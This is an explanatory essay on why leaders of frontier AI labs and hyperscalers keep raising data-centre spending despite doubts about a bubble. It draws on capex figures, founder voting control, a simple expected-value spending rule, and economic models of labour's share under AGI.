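# Why AI leaders keep racing despite doubts: control of future wealth, herd behaviour and fear of missing out

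## The spending, the doubts and the people who decide

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems raise their spending every few months. Several of the people who run them have said in public that the boom may be a bubble, that the technology is dangerous, or both. There are several possible explanations for why they keep spending. Customers may want more computing than the companies can supply. Leaders may be copying one another, or may fear missing a gain that everyone else enjoys. Or they may fear that a rival will control a system that captures most future wealth, in which case spending too much would seem a smaller mistake than spending too little.

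A frontier lab trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. A hyperscaler runs very large data centres and rents out computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are hyperscalers, and analysts usually include Meta, the owner of Facebook, though it builds mainly for its own use. Labs and hyperscalers depend on each other. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the cloud order books at Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

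The labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of that work. People disagree about how much these ideas drive the spending, and some companies use the words with investors more readily than others.

### What the companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Listed companies give investors a forecast of it, which the market calls guidance. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the guidance of the four largest builders for the year 2026:

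| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn+ (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $640bn+ | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The only cut in the October column is Microsoft's, which the company blamed on outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Meta's upper figure is slightly uncertain. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) gives it as $140 billion, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) mentions a change only at the bottom of the range, which fits Fitzgerald's $145 billion.

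In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent a record of more than $210 billion. This was 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025, and also equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, more than double its spending a year before. The four had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, and their guidance implies at least another $200 billion in the fourth quarter. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

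All this has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow was about $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, though an inventory bill and a European Commission fine made it worse. Meta's fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion in a year, Gerut reports. None of them is close to running out of money. Meta alone had over $82 billion in cash and securities, Phillips notes. But a company with negative free cash flow must draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building, so it needs other people's consent more than it used to.

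The largest figure in circulation is for future spending. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports a Bloomberg count, published on October 30, of what Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year before, and Meta more than $800 billion. The total includes $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion in other orders.

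Some of the leases behind this figure run for 30 years, so the yearly burden is far smaller than the total. The companies report their commitments in different ways, and some of the money, such as Meta's hardware orders and Alphabet's and Amazon's content deals, is unrelated to data centres. A similar count in July came to $2.4 trillion but left out Oracle, so part of the apparent increase comes from adding that company. Morgan Stanley's separate $3 trillion figure covers seven companies, including Nvidia, and counts only commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

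The labs have also committed to future spending. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the papers Anthropic filed in October for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. Adding these sums to the hyperscalers' totals would count some data centres twice, since hyperscalers often build because a lab has promised to rent.

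### Four separate doubts

People who call AI a bubble may doubt that the technology will work, that the companies building it will keep the profits, that the equipment will earn back its cost before it ages, or that the technology is safe. Someone can hold any of these doubts without the rest, and events since 2025 have supported some far more than others.

The doubt about whether AI works has held up worst. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Todd himself had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Revenue also exceeded expectations. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue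 to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion a year in July. People can still dispute how far the progress will go, but it is hard to argue that the product does not work or that nobody wants it.

A company can build something of enormous value and still not keep the profits, because rivals may compete the price down to cost or chip suppliers may take the margin. The evidence so far is mixed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that its $80 billion loss came from an accounting rule that forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors as the company's value rose. Yet Anthropic also tells investors, on Mowshowitz's reading, that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. This suggests that Anthropic does not consider its profits secure.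 Meta says that its Muse AI is very expensive to run and will become profitable once costs fall and revenue grows large enough. It expects a more than tenfold gain in cost efficiency within a year.

The spending also has to pay off quickly, as Alphabet's accounts show. About 65% of what Alphabet invested in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking gear, to which it assigns a useful life of six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. If all $51.4 billion of the quarter's capital expenditure was technical, as nearly all of it was, Alphabet bought about $33 billion of gear in three months and must earn back some $5.6 billion a year on it until 2032. If newer chips make that gear uncompetitive after three years, the yearly figure doubles. Customers arriving three years late would have much the same effect, even if as many came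 as Alphabet had hoped.

Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told analysts in October that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but that the opportunity does not come in that form. He believes that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* recounts that Jassy had earlier compared the spending to the first years of AWS, when Amazon also spent well ahead of demand. That investment paid off handsomely, but it cost a fraction of what Amazon is spending now. Shareholders are less patient. In February, the analyst Gil Luria summed up their mood in Fortune (2026) as "you're investing all our money", and Gartner, a research firm, has since warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

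As AI becomes more capable, doubts about whether it works weaken, but doubts about its safety grow. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorsed the safety concerns in May 2023, when they signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2026 developers still have no reliable way to confirm that a highly capable system will do what they intend. Investors hear rather little about these concerns. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing touches only briefly on existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and judges that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot".

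So the doubts that remain at the end of 2026 are about profit, timing and safety. The leaders' best-known admissions, all from the second half of 2025, are of this kind. In August Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that somebody would lose a phenomenal amount of money. In September Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, acknowledged that the company might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars. In October Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told an audience in Turin that AI was an industrial bubble, the kind that ruins some investors and leaves useful inventions behind. In November Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told the BBC that the boom had elements of irrationality and that no company, including Alphabet, would be immune if the bubble burst.

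All four were saying that prices had run ahead of profits, not that AI would fail. Altman, at almost the same moment, called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Their companies then went on buying. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest builders spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, just as these remarks began, and nearly twice that a year later.

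### Who can say yes or no

At several of these companies, outside shareholders who doubt the spending don't have the power to stop it, usually because the company has issued classes of shares with different voting rights. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys carry one.

Zuckerberg's control is the clearest. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, he had 60.8% of the votes in April. By October he owned about 13.4% of the company but had 60.6% of the votes, enough, as Gerut points out, to elect every director on his own. Meta's directors opposed a shareholder proposal at the 2026 meeting about the company's two-class share structure, arguing that the structure lets management think about the long term.

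In October Meta also announced a new class of shares with no votes. These let it raise money for AI without diluting Zuckerberg's control, as Hoffman (2026) explains in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, but AI was not the only reason for creating them. Gerut reports that the negotiations also dealt with Zuckerberg's philanthropic pledges and a possible wealth tax in California, and that a committee of directors at one point discussed resigning. Zuckerberg's control was also in little immediate danger, since Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his voting majority.

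Alphabet's two founders can overrule its hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if they vote together. Alphabet (2026) lists Larry Page with 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin with 25.3%, a combined majority, while Pichai has less than 1%.

Elon Musk's lab, xAI, now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when the company published its listing documents in May 2026 (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). Pension-fund overseers objected to the terms of the listing in a letter (Fortune, 2026). Only holders of Class B shares can remove Musk, and he controls those shares, so he can't be dismissed unless he votes for it.

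Anthropic has proposed a more elaborate arrangement, in which its seven co-founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would elect most of the directors. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which would become an effective check only after enough founders had left.

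When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the operating company's directors and held about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. Altman has no founder's block of votes. The board dismissed him in November 2023, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Control of OpenAI therefore depends partly on its staff, who are its main asset and can quit, as well as on formal voting power.

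Amazon and Microsoft look more like ordinary corporations. Amazon has a single class of shares with one vote each. Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* puts Jassy's holding at 2.3 million shares, which is about 0.02% of the company. Bezos, now executive chair, owns nearly all of the 8.9% held by directors and executives. Microsoft's Satya Nadella is likewise a hired chief executive with a very small stake. Jassy and Nadella both answer to dispersed shareholders, who could in principle elect directors willing to replace them.

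Founder control evidently makes it easier to ignore sceptical investors, but it does not seem to be necessary for heavy spending. If entrenched founders were the whole explanation, Amazon should be the most cautious of the four companies, but its spending guidance is the highest. Meta's guidance is the lowest in dollars but not proportionally, since its capital expenditure in the third quarter was more than half of its revenue.

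Votes in an AI company matter because they may bring control over its AI systems, meaning the power to decide what they are used for and who receives the gains. Owning shares does not guarantee this control. A member of the public who bought Anthropic stock under the proposed terms, for example, would own part of the company but control almost nothing.

"Losing control" can mean two things, and writers on AI switch between them. A leader may lose control to a rival, in which case the AI system works as intended but somebody else directs it and divides the proceeds. Or everyone may lose control to AI systems that act in ways no human can correct. Fear of a rival gives a leader a reason to go faster, while fear of AI itself is a reason to slow down. Many of the people who run frontier labs say they have both fears.

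## The argument that leaders race to keep control

A leader who fears a rival more than a bad investment may go on spending through a great deal of doubt. Set out in full, the argument from control has four premises:

1. AI may become a system that captures most future wealth.
2. Whoever leads early would hold that system durably, so latecomers could not win it back.
3. Being shut out is worse than having spent too much.
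4. The people who decide believe this enough to act on it, and they have the power to act.

If all four hold, doubt about the investment will not stop the spending.

This argument explains behaviour, so its first three premises don't have to be true. Leaders only have to believe them to some degree. If dozens of firms end up sharing AI's profits, the race will have been a mistake, but fear of losing control could still have caused it. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which concerns the beliefs of a few people and is the hardest to check.

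Outsiders have stated the argument more plainly than the leaders have. *Keep the Future Human*, an online essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, contends that companies and nations want both the products of superintelligence and "the power to control who gets access to them and how they're used", and that each competitor assumes it would be the best holder of that power. In a 2024 interview, which Markowitz quotes, the investor Gavin Baker said that the people who control the largest technology companies believe they are racing to create a "Digital God" worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars, and that losing would threaten their companies' existence. Baker is a well-placed observer, but he was describing other people's beliefs.

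Some leaders have come close to stating premise 1. Sam Altman once said that OpenAI, if it succeeded, might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach. Altman added that no single group of investors should have that value, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026 that a business with the only superintelligence would outcompete all others.

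They give premise 2 less support. Zuckerberg's essay also observes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. Advisor Perspectives (2025) recounts that OpenAI decided in May 2025 to drop its limit on investors' returns, explaining that the limit had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate but no longer did with many in the field. The explanation was convenient, since investors stood to gain from the change. Still, a leader who believes it should fear falling behind for a while, not being shut out for good. Zuckerberg makes one exception, for AI that improves itself. It might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt and end up with more effective computing power than everyone else combined.

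AI companies may also select for people who already believe in AGI. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, expected OpenAI to attract mainly people who found AGI credible enough to merit decisive action. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the distortions in frontier AI. The winner's curse arises when nobody knows what a prize is worth, because the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated it most. If that happens in AI, the leaders who spend the most will hold stronger beliefs about AGI than the average executive does.

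### A rule for spending under doubt

A short calculation shows why doubt may matter so little. Let p be the chance that the prize exists, V its value to the company that holds it, and L the company's loss if a rival holds it. Spending an extra sum C raises the company's chance of being the holder by d. The company should spend if

p × d × (V + L) > C

V and L are added together because a company that wins instead of losing gains V and avoids L. The sum is multiplied by d, the probability that the spending turns a loss into a win, and by p, the probability that there is a prize to win. The company's starting position doesn't matter, so a laggard has as much reason to spend as a front-runner if the money improves their chances equally.

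If C is $200 billion and spending it raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points (d = 0.1), the company breaks even at a p of 40% when V + L is $5 trillion. The break-even p falls to 10% when V + L is $20 trillion, and to 2% when it is $100 trillion. The last two columns use lower values of d.

| V + L | Break-even p if d = 0.1 | If d = 0.05 | If d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 40% | 80% | never worth it |
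| $20 trillion | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| $100 trillion | 2% | 4% | 20% |

All these values are guesses, but some people in the industry seem to think in such sums. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, by abundanist, criticises a belief among lab heads and investors that the first lab to reach AGI will capture roughly the whole value of white-collar work, about $9 trillion a year in the United States. A permanent income of that size, discounted at 10%, is worth $90 trillion today. If a company kept a twentieth of it as profit, its prize would be worth $4.5 trillion. The values in the table therefore range from a small share of the value of American white-collar work to slightly more than all of it.

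Suppose a leader grows more doubtful and p falls from 50% to 25%. With d at 0.1, the leader stops spending if $5 trillion is at stake, but not if $20 trillion is, because p would then have to fall below 10%. At $100 trillion, a leader can think it very likely that the prize will never exist and still build.

Doubt about d, the amount by which the spending improves a company's chances of winning, weakens the argument more. If $200 billion improves those chances by only one percentage point, even a $20 trillion prize must be certain to exist for the company to break even on average. Each company's d also shrinks when its rivals match the spending. Economists study this problem in models of contests in which everyone pays for their effort, win or lose.

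The doubts that leaders voice mostly don't change p. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg called a collapse "definitely a possibility" and pointed to the railways and the dot-com boom, when companies went under and left valuable assets behind. A leader can expect the same to happen with AI and still think superintelligence is just as likely. Doubt about who will keep the profits lowers V. Doubt about timing lowers d, because servers that a company buys too early will be obsolete before they can help it win.

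Safety does not appear in the rule. A leader who cared about it would subtract the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by how much the spending raises its probability, and if the harm were large enough, this would outweigh the prize. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed how serious the stakes are, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a leader who expects rivals to build the same system anyway will think that one more company adds little danger. Much of the harm would also fall on other people. Trout examines whether AI companies are "judgment-proof", meaning that they own too little to pay for the damage they could cause. Such a company has less to lose from a disaster than the public does.

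### Pichai and Zuckerberg on spending too little

Two well-known remarks fit this rule. Sundar Pichai made the earlier one on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), when Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked whether the hyperscalers might have built too much by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was $13 billion.

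Pichai's reasons were commercial. AI would improve Search, YouTube and Cloud at once, and surplus infrastructure would stay useful across the company for a long time. In terms of the rule this lowers C, since a company that can reuse its equipment loses only part of what it spends. If it recovers half, every threshold in the table halves. (Long usefulness is truer of buildings than of servers.)

On the same call Pichai said that the models were roughly converging on similar basic capabilities, which would be an odd thing to say if he expected one of them to capture the world's wealth. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Alphabet's cloud revenue grew 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 on strong demand for AI. That growth can't settle what he feared in 2024, but his remarks then can be explained without a fear of losing control.

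In a podcast interview on September 18, 2025, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025), Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* (Smith, 2025) quotes him as saying that a company that planned for superintelligence in five years, when it was possible in three, would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology in history for new products and value creation.

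The stated fear here is also of being late to a market. Zuckerberg confined the claim to "a company like Meta" (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). Six weeks later, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said Meta could use surplus computing to improve recommendations and advertising, or rent it to the outsiders who were asking for capacity almost every week. At worst, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would take some loss while it grew into the capacity. He doubted that any one company would be best at everything, but thought the best company at each capability would take much of that capability's value.

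According to Lazarus, Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta's survival does not depend on AI's success. This weakens the argument from control less than it might seem to, because Zuckerberg was talking about a world in which AI disappoints, while the argument concerns one in which AI succeeds and somebody else controls it.

Ordinary caution could be enough to justify risking $200 billion. Meta's operating income in the third quarter of 2025 was $20.5 billion, or about $80 billion a year, and a permanent income of that size, discounted at 10%, is worth about $800 billion. If Zuckerberg thought there was an even chance that superintelligence would arrive soon, and that the spending would then raise Meta's chance of keeping its business by 50 percentage points, protecting the existing business would justify the risk. If he thought the spending would add only ten points, there would have to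 be $4 trillion at stake. The same decision could therefore come from an enormous prize and a small d, or from the existing business and a large d, and Zuckerberg's words are consistent with both.

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in 2025 that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, would not be "a meaningful driver of revenue" that year or the next, according to The Stack. But better AI was already raising Meta's advertising sales, so the company had a commercial reason to build AI even before anyone bought a chatbot from it.

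By August 2026 Zuckerberg had said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. In his essay, he proposes that Meta, the other frontier labs and the cloud companies together build enough computing to stay competitive in self-improving AI while keeping most of their capacity under people's direction. Platformer observed that the danger for Zuckerberg is that someone else might monopolise AI systems, not that people might lose control of them.

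This statement makes nearly the whole argument that leaders race to keep control, and the man who made it has the votes to act on it. It also suits a company that wants to keep building and does not want governments to delay its models. It came eleven months after the remark about misspending, which on its own is evidence of little more than commercial caution.

### The resemblance to Pascal's wager

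The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a sensible person should live as though God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The spending rule can be abused in the same way. Anyone can make V large enough to justify any C, so the rule cannot explain why a company chose to spend a particular amount. If a leader values the prize at $1,000 trillion and d is still 0.1, a 1% chance that the prize exists justifies spending $1 trillion. If V is Altman's light cone, there is hardly any limit to the spending the rule could justify.

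Pascal's critics also objected that a different god might punish the same devotion. Similarly, the race to build AI might end in human extinction. A leader who should be moved by a tiny chance of owning the future should also treat a tiny chance of extinction as a reason to stop.

A defender can answer that the leaders' probabilities are not tiny. Pascal's reasoning is suspect because it depends entirely on the size of the reward, but a leader who puts $20 trillion at stake needs a p of 10%, and people can debate such figures using ordinary evidence about markets and technology. The rule also applies to each additional sum, so diminishing returns eventually make further spending not worthwhile. With p at 10% and $20 trillion at stake, another $10 billion is worth spending only if it raises the chance of winning by at least half a percentage point.

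This answer defends the argument fairly well as an explanation of the spending, since an exaggerated V can move people as much as an accurate one. It does much less to show that the spending is wise. Even as an explanation, the rule can't be confirmed by spending totals alone, because unless leaders state their V, p and d in advance, an observer can choose values that fit whatever they spend.

### What a billionaire has to gain

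Someone with $200 billion could spend $1 billion a year on personal pleasures for 200 years, even without earning interest. More money would hardly change how they live, so the prospect of winning trillions should not tempt them. If they race anyway, they must want something else from winning, such as power, purpose or rank.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre attributes the race to the pursuit of power, though he allows that the companies see themselves as responsible stewards of it. Irpan explains OpenAI more by its sense of purpose. In his account, people who think AGI may be near and want it to go well have to raise money for hardware and talent, or lose their influence over how the technology develops. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, suggests that the prestige and personal satisfaction of winning might be overwhelming.

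The desire to come first fits poorly with the argument that leaders race to keep control. A leader can enjoy winning without caring what the system does afterwards, and may hate to lose even when the prize is worth little. The desire to make AI serve a particular purpose fits better, because it requires a say in how people use AI.

Money still matters to people below the top leaders. Ethics Unwrapped describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. When asked how he could keep building it, he said, "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car".

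The objection is right about the motive, but it does not make the race any less likely, because losing money also matters little to someone this rich. Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta. If the company wasted $200 billion, his share of the loss would be about $27 billion, which would not change how he lives either. A person who barely feels the loss needs only a moderate desire for power or purpose to go ahead. The real problem for the argument is that V becomes harder to measure, since nobody can say how many dollars a founder would give up for influence over the future.

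Hired chief executives such as Andy Jassy and Satya Nadella differ because their shareholders do want more money. For them, V can still be measured in dollars.

### Shares in the winner

A leader who feared only for their personal fortune could buy shares in all the leading labs, which would be cheaper than racing. The shares would gain value if AI succeeded, but they would not give the leader control over the system itself.

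OpenAI built its 2019 structure on this difference. It said at the time that its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and that anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, which kept control. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion but had no right to direct the company. According to OpenAI, the 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares, whose value rises in proportion to the company's, but left the foundation in control.

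Users have less control than shareholders do. Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal AI agent, which he describes as putting power in people's hands. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that access is not power, and that an agent from one of the world's largest platforms does not give its user personal control over AI.

An investor who owned the same percentage of every competitor would not care which of them won. For that investor, any money the companies spend purely to beat one another is wasted. A founder whose fortune is mostly in one company cannot easily diversify this way without selling the shares that carry votes. If leaders race to keep control, diversified shareholders should want more restraint than founders do.

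For a company, a stake in a rival is a weak hedge. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. Suppose a company owned that share of its only rival, V was $20 trillion and L was zero. The company would still miss 73% of the prize if the rival won, and the break-even p for a $200 billion outlay would rise only from 10% to about 14%. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and still has the highest spending guidance of the four largest builders. But Amazon also builds to rent computing to labs, which weakens this as evidence that a stake in a rival does little to curb spending.

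Shares may not even protect a leader's wealth if someone else has sole control of a superintelligence. A shareholder's claim is worth only what the people in control will honour or a court can enforce. Someone with sole control could decide what to charge, whom to serve and whether to pay dividends, and a court might struggle to compel them. A minority stake might be worth less the more completely premise 1 came true. So even a leader who cared only about money would have some reason to want control.

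*Keep the Future Human* argues that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Aguirre repeated this doubt in his reply to Zuckerberg's essay. If he is right, the winner of the race would control a company but not the system it had built, and V would be far smaller than the racers suppose. Leaders who disagree with him would still race.

Zuckerberg hopes to keep people in charge by having many AI systems check one another. He also writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect all of them himself.

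## Could the owner of one AI system capture most future wealth?

The idea that the owner of one AI system could capture most future wealth combines two claims. The first is that AI will shift income from workers to owners of capital, and the second is that a single owner will end up with most of that income. Several economists find the first claim plausible, at least in the long run, but it could come true without the second.

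### Workers' share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. Capital's share is the rest, which goes to the owners of companies, machines, buildings and land. Labour's share has been roughly 60% for a very long time, although machines have taken over much work since the Industrial Revolution. In the United States, it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that changes in accounting may explain the whole decline.

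The usual explanation for this stability is that capital and labour are complements. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the worker's time becomes more valuable. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that advanced AI and robotics would break this mechanism, because a robot that needs no worker stays useful however many robots there are, and its owner can keep adding more.

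The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of what would follow. People or computers can do any task, and each task takes a certain amount of computing power, or compute. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every task with a finite amount of compute. Some tasks, such as producing energy, must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and as compute becomes abundant, machines take on all of these. Others, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, may stay with people. In the simplest case, where machines can profitably do everything, total output is

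A × (Q + H)

Q is the compute that machines supply, H is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns A multiplied by the compute their work saves. Labour's share is therefore H / (Q + H). It is 50% when Q equals H, 10% when Q is nine times H, and 1% when Q is 99 times H. Since Q can keep growing and H can't, labour's share approaches zero.

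Labour's share of income could take a while to fall. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, the world's eight billion brains together have about 80,000 times the capacity of its computers. If machines needed as much compute as a brain to do the same work, computing capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold before labour's share fell to half. Machines may need far less, in which case labour's share would fall much sooner.

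Labour's share of income can shrink without wages falling. Restrepo imagines a group of workers who leave the AGI economy and produce things the old way. They could still earn what they earned before, so if they choose to stay, they must be earning at least that much. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would raise average American wages while labour's share fell, although inequality could grow and some workers could end up worse off.

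Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already gain from partial automation and could lose if the remaining work is automated. The workers who leave would also need land, energy and minerals, and the machines' owners might outbid them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if these resources stay scarce, but expects AGI to help expand their supply. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income collapses only if the tasks that need people disappear faster than better tools and more capital raise the value of the remaining human work.

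### Goods that only people can make

Labour's share could also stay high because people want some things from other people. A concert by human musicians is one example. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such things could be enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of goods that machines make and L the quantity that people make. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. But machine-made goods keep multiplying, and each extra one is worth less. If L stays at 1, people's work attracts 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Labour's share goes up because machines have made everything else almost worthless at the margin.

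Trammell still doubts that this will happen. Other things will also stay scarce, including natural resources, patented products and whatever people buy to get ahead of a rival, such as weapons or legal services. Time is scarce as well, and people who spend an evening at a concert give up machine-made entertainment that may be much better. People may also spend their money on new products. Trammell told Patel to picture a Mongolian of the distant past predicting the effects of automation, who might have expected people to get their fill of yurts, yogurt and horses and spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented more things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP.

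Imas thinks performers are the wrong example. AI could do most of a doctor's tasks while patients still paid extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by AI. The human print lost much of its value when buyers learned there were 500 copies, while the AI print lost none. Imas doesn't claim to know how much of the economy works like this, because nobody has collected the data. Trammell agrees the answer is uncertain, though he expects labour's share to fall.

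So a large transfer from workers to owners is plausible if AI can do nearly all work, but it is not certain.

### Many owners or one

Even if the whole of labour's share of income went to capital, it could be divided among millions of shareholders, though very unequally. Trammell and Patel note that 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, and that the Gini coefficient for public stock ownership, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, is well over 0.9. Private companies, where much of the new AI wealth is growing, have even fewer owners. Trammell and Patel expect this inequality to keep widening because the rich save more and get better returns. But they are describing wealth held by a class of investors, which is much less concentrated than wealth held by one company.

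In Restrepo's model, markets are competitive and every unit of compute earns the same, so a company with 5% of the compute gets about 5% of the income that compute earns. To get most of that income, the company would have to own most of the world's compute or be the only one that knew how to use compute to do the work.

If several frontier labs learn to build AGI, competition will limit what each can charge, and much of the income will go to whoever owns the chips and data centres. There is some sign of this already. Patel observed in the interview that an H100, an Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Hyperscalers, which build data centres, can therefore expect a share of the gains without winning any race, so they have a reason to build even if they don't expect one system to dominate.

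### How one lab could pull away

AI that speeds up AI research is the most direct route to a sole winner. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper on competition among AI developers, that a lab with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones, so its lead keeps growing if progress does not get harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and the lead snowballs into a large monopoly.

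A lead of a few months can become decisive if AI progress speeds up. Suppose two labs follow the same path, three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable than the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000 times as capable. The follower would still reach the same point three months later. To make the lead last, the leader would have to use those months to stop the follower from catching up, perhaps by buying up the available chips or disabling the follower's systems.

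Restrepo's model has no such explosion. Technology improves faster when AI does the science, but growth still depends on how quickly people add compute, so an infinite explosion would require an explosion of compute. However, Restrepo assumes that the compute each task needs eventually settles at a fixed level. This excludes the case that worries people most, in which AI keeps finding ways to do more with the same chips. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats it as an open question whether such gains would shrink with each step.

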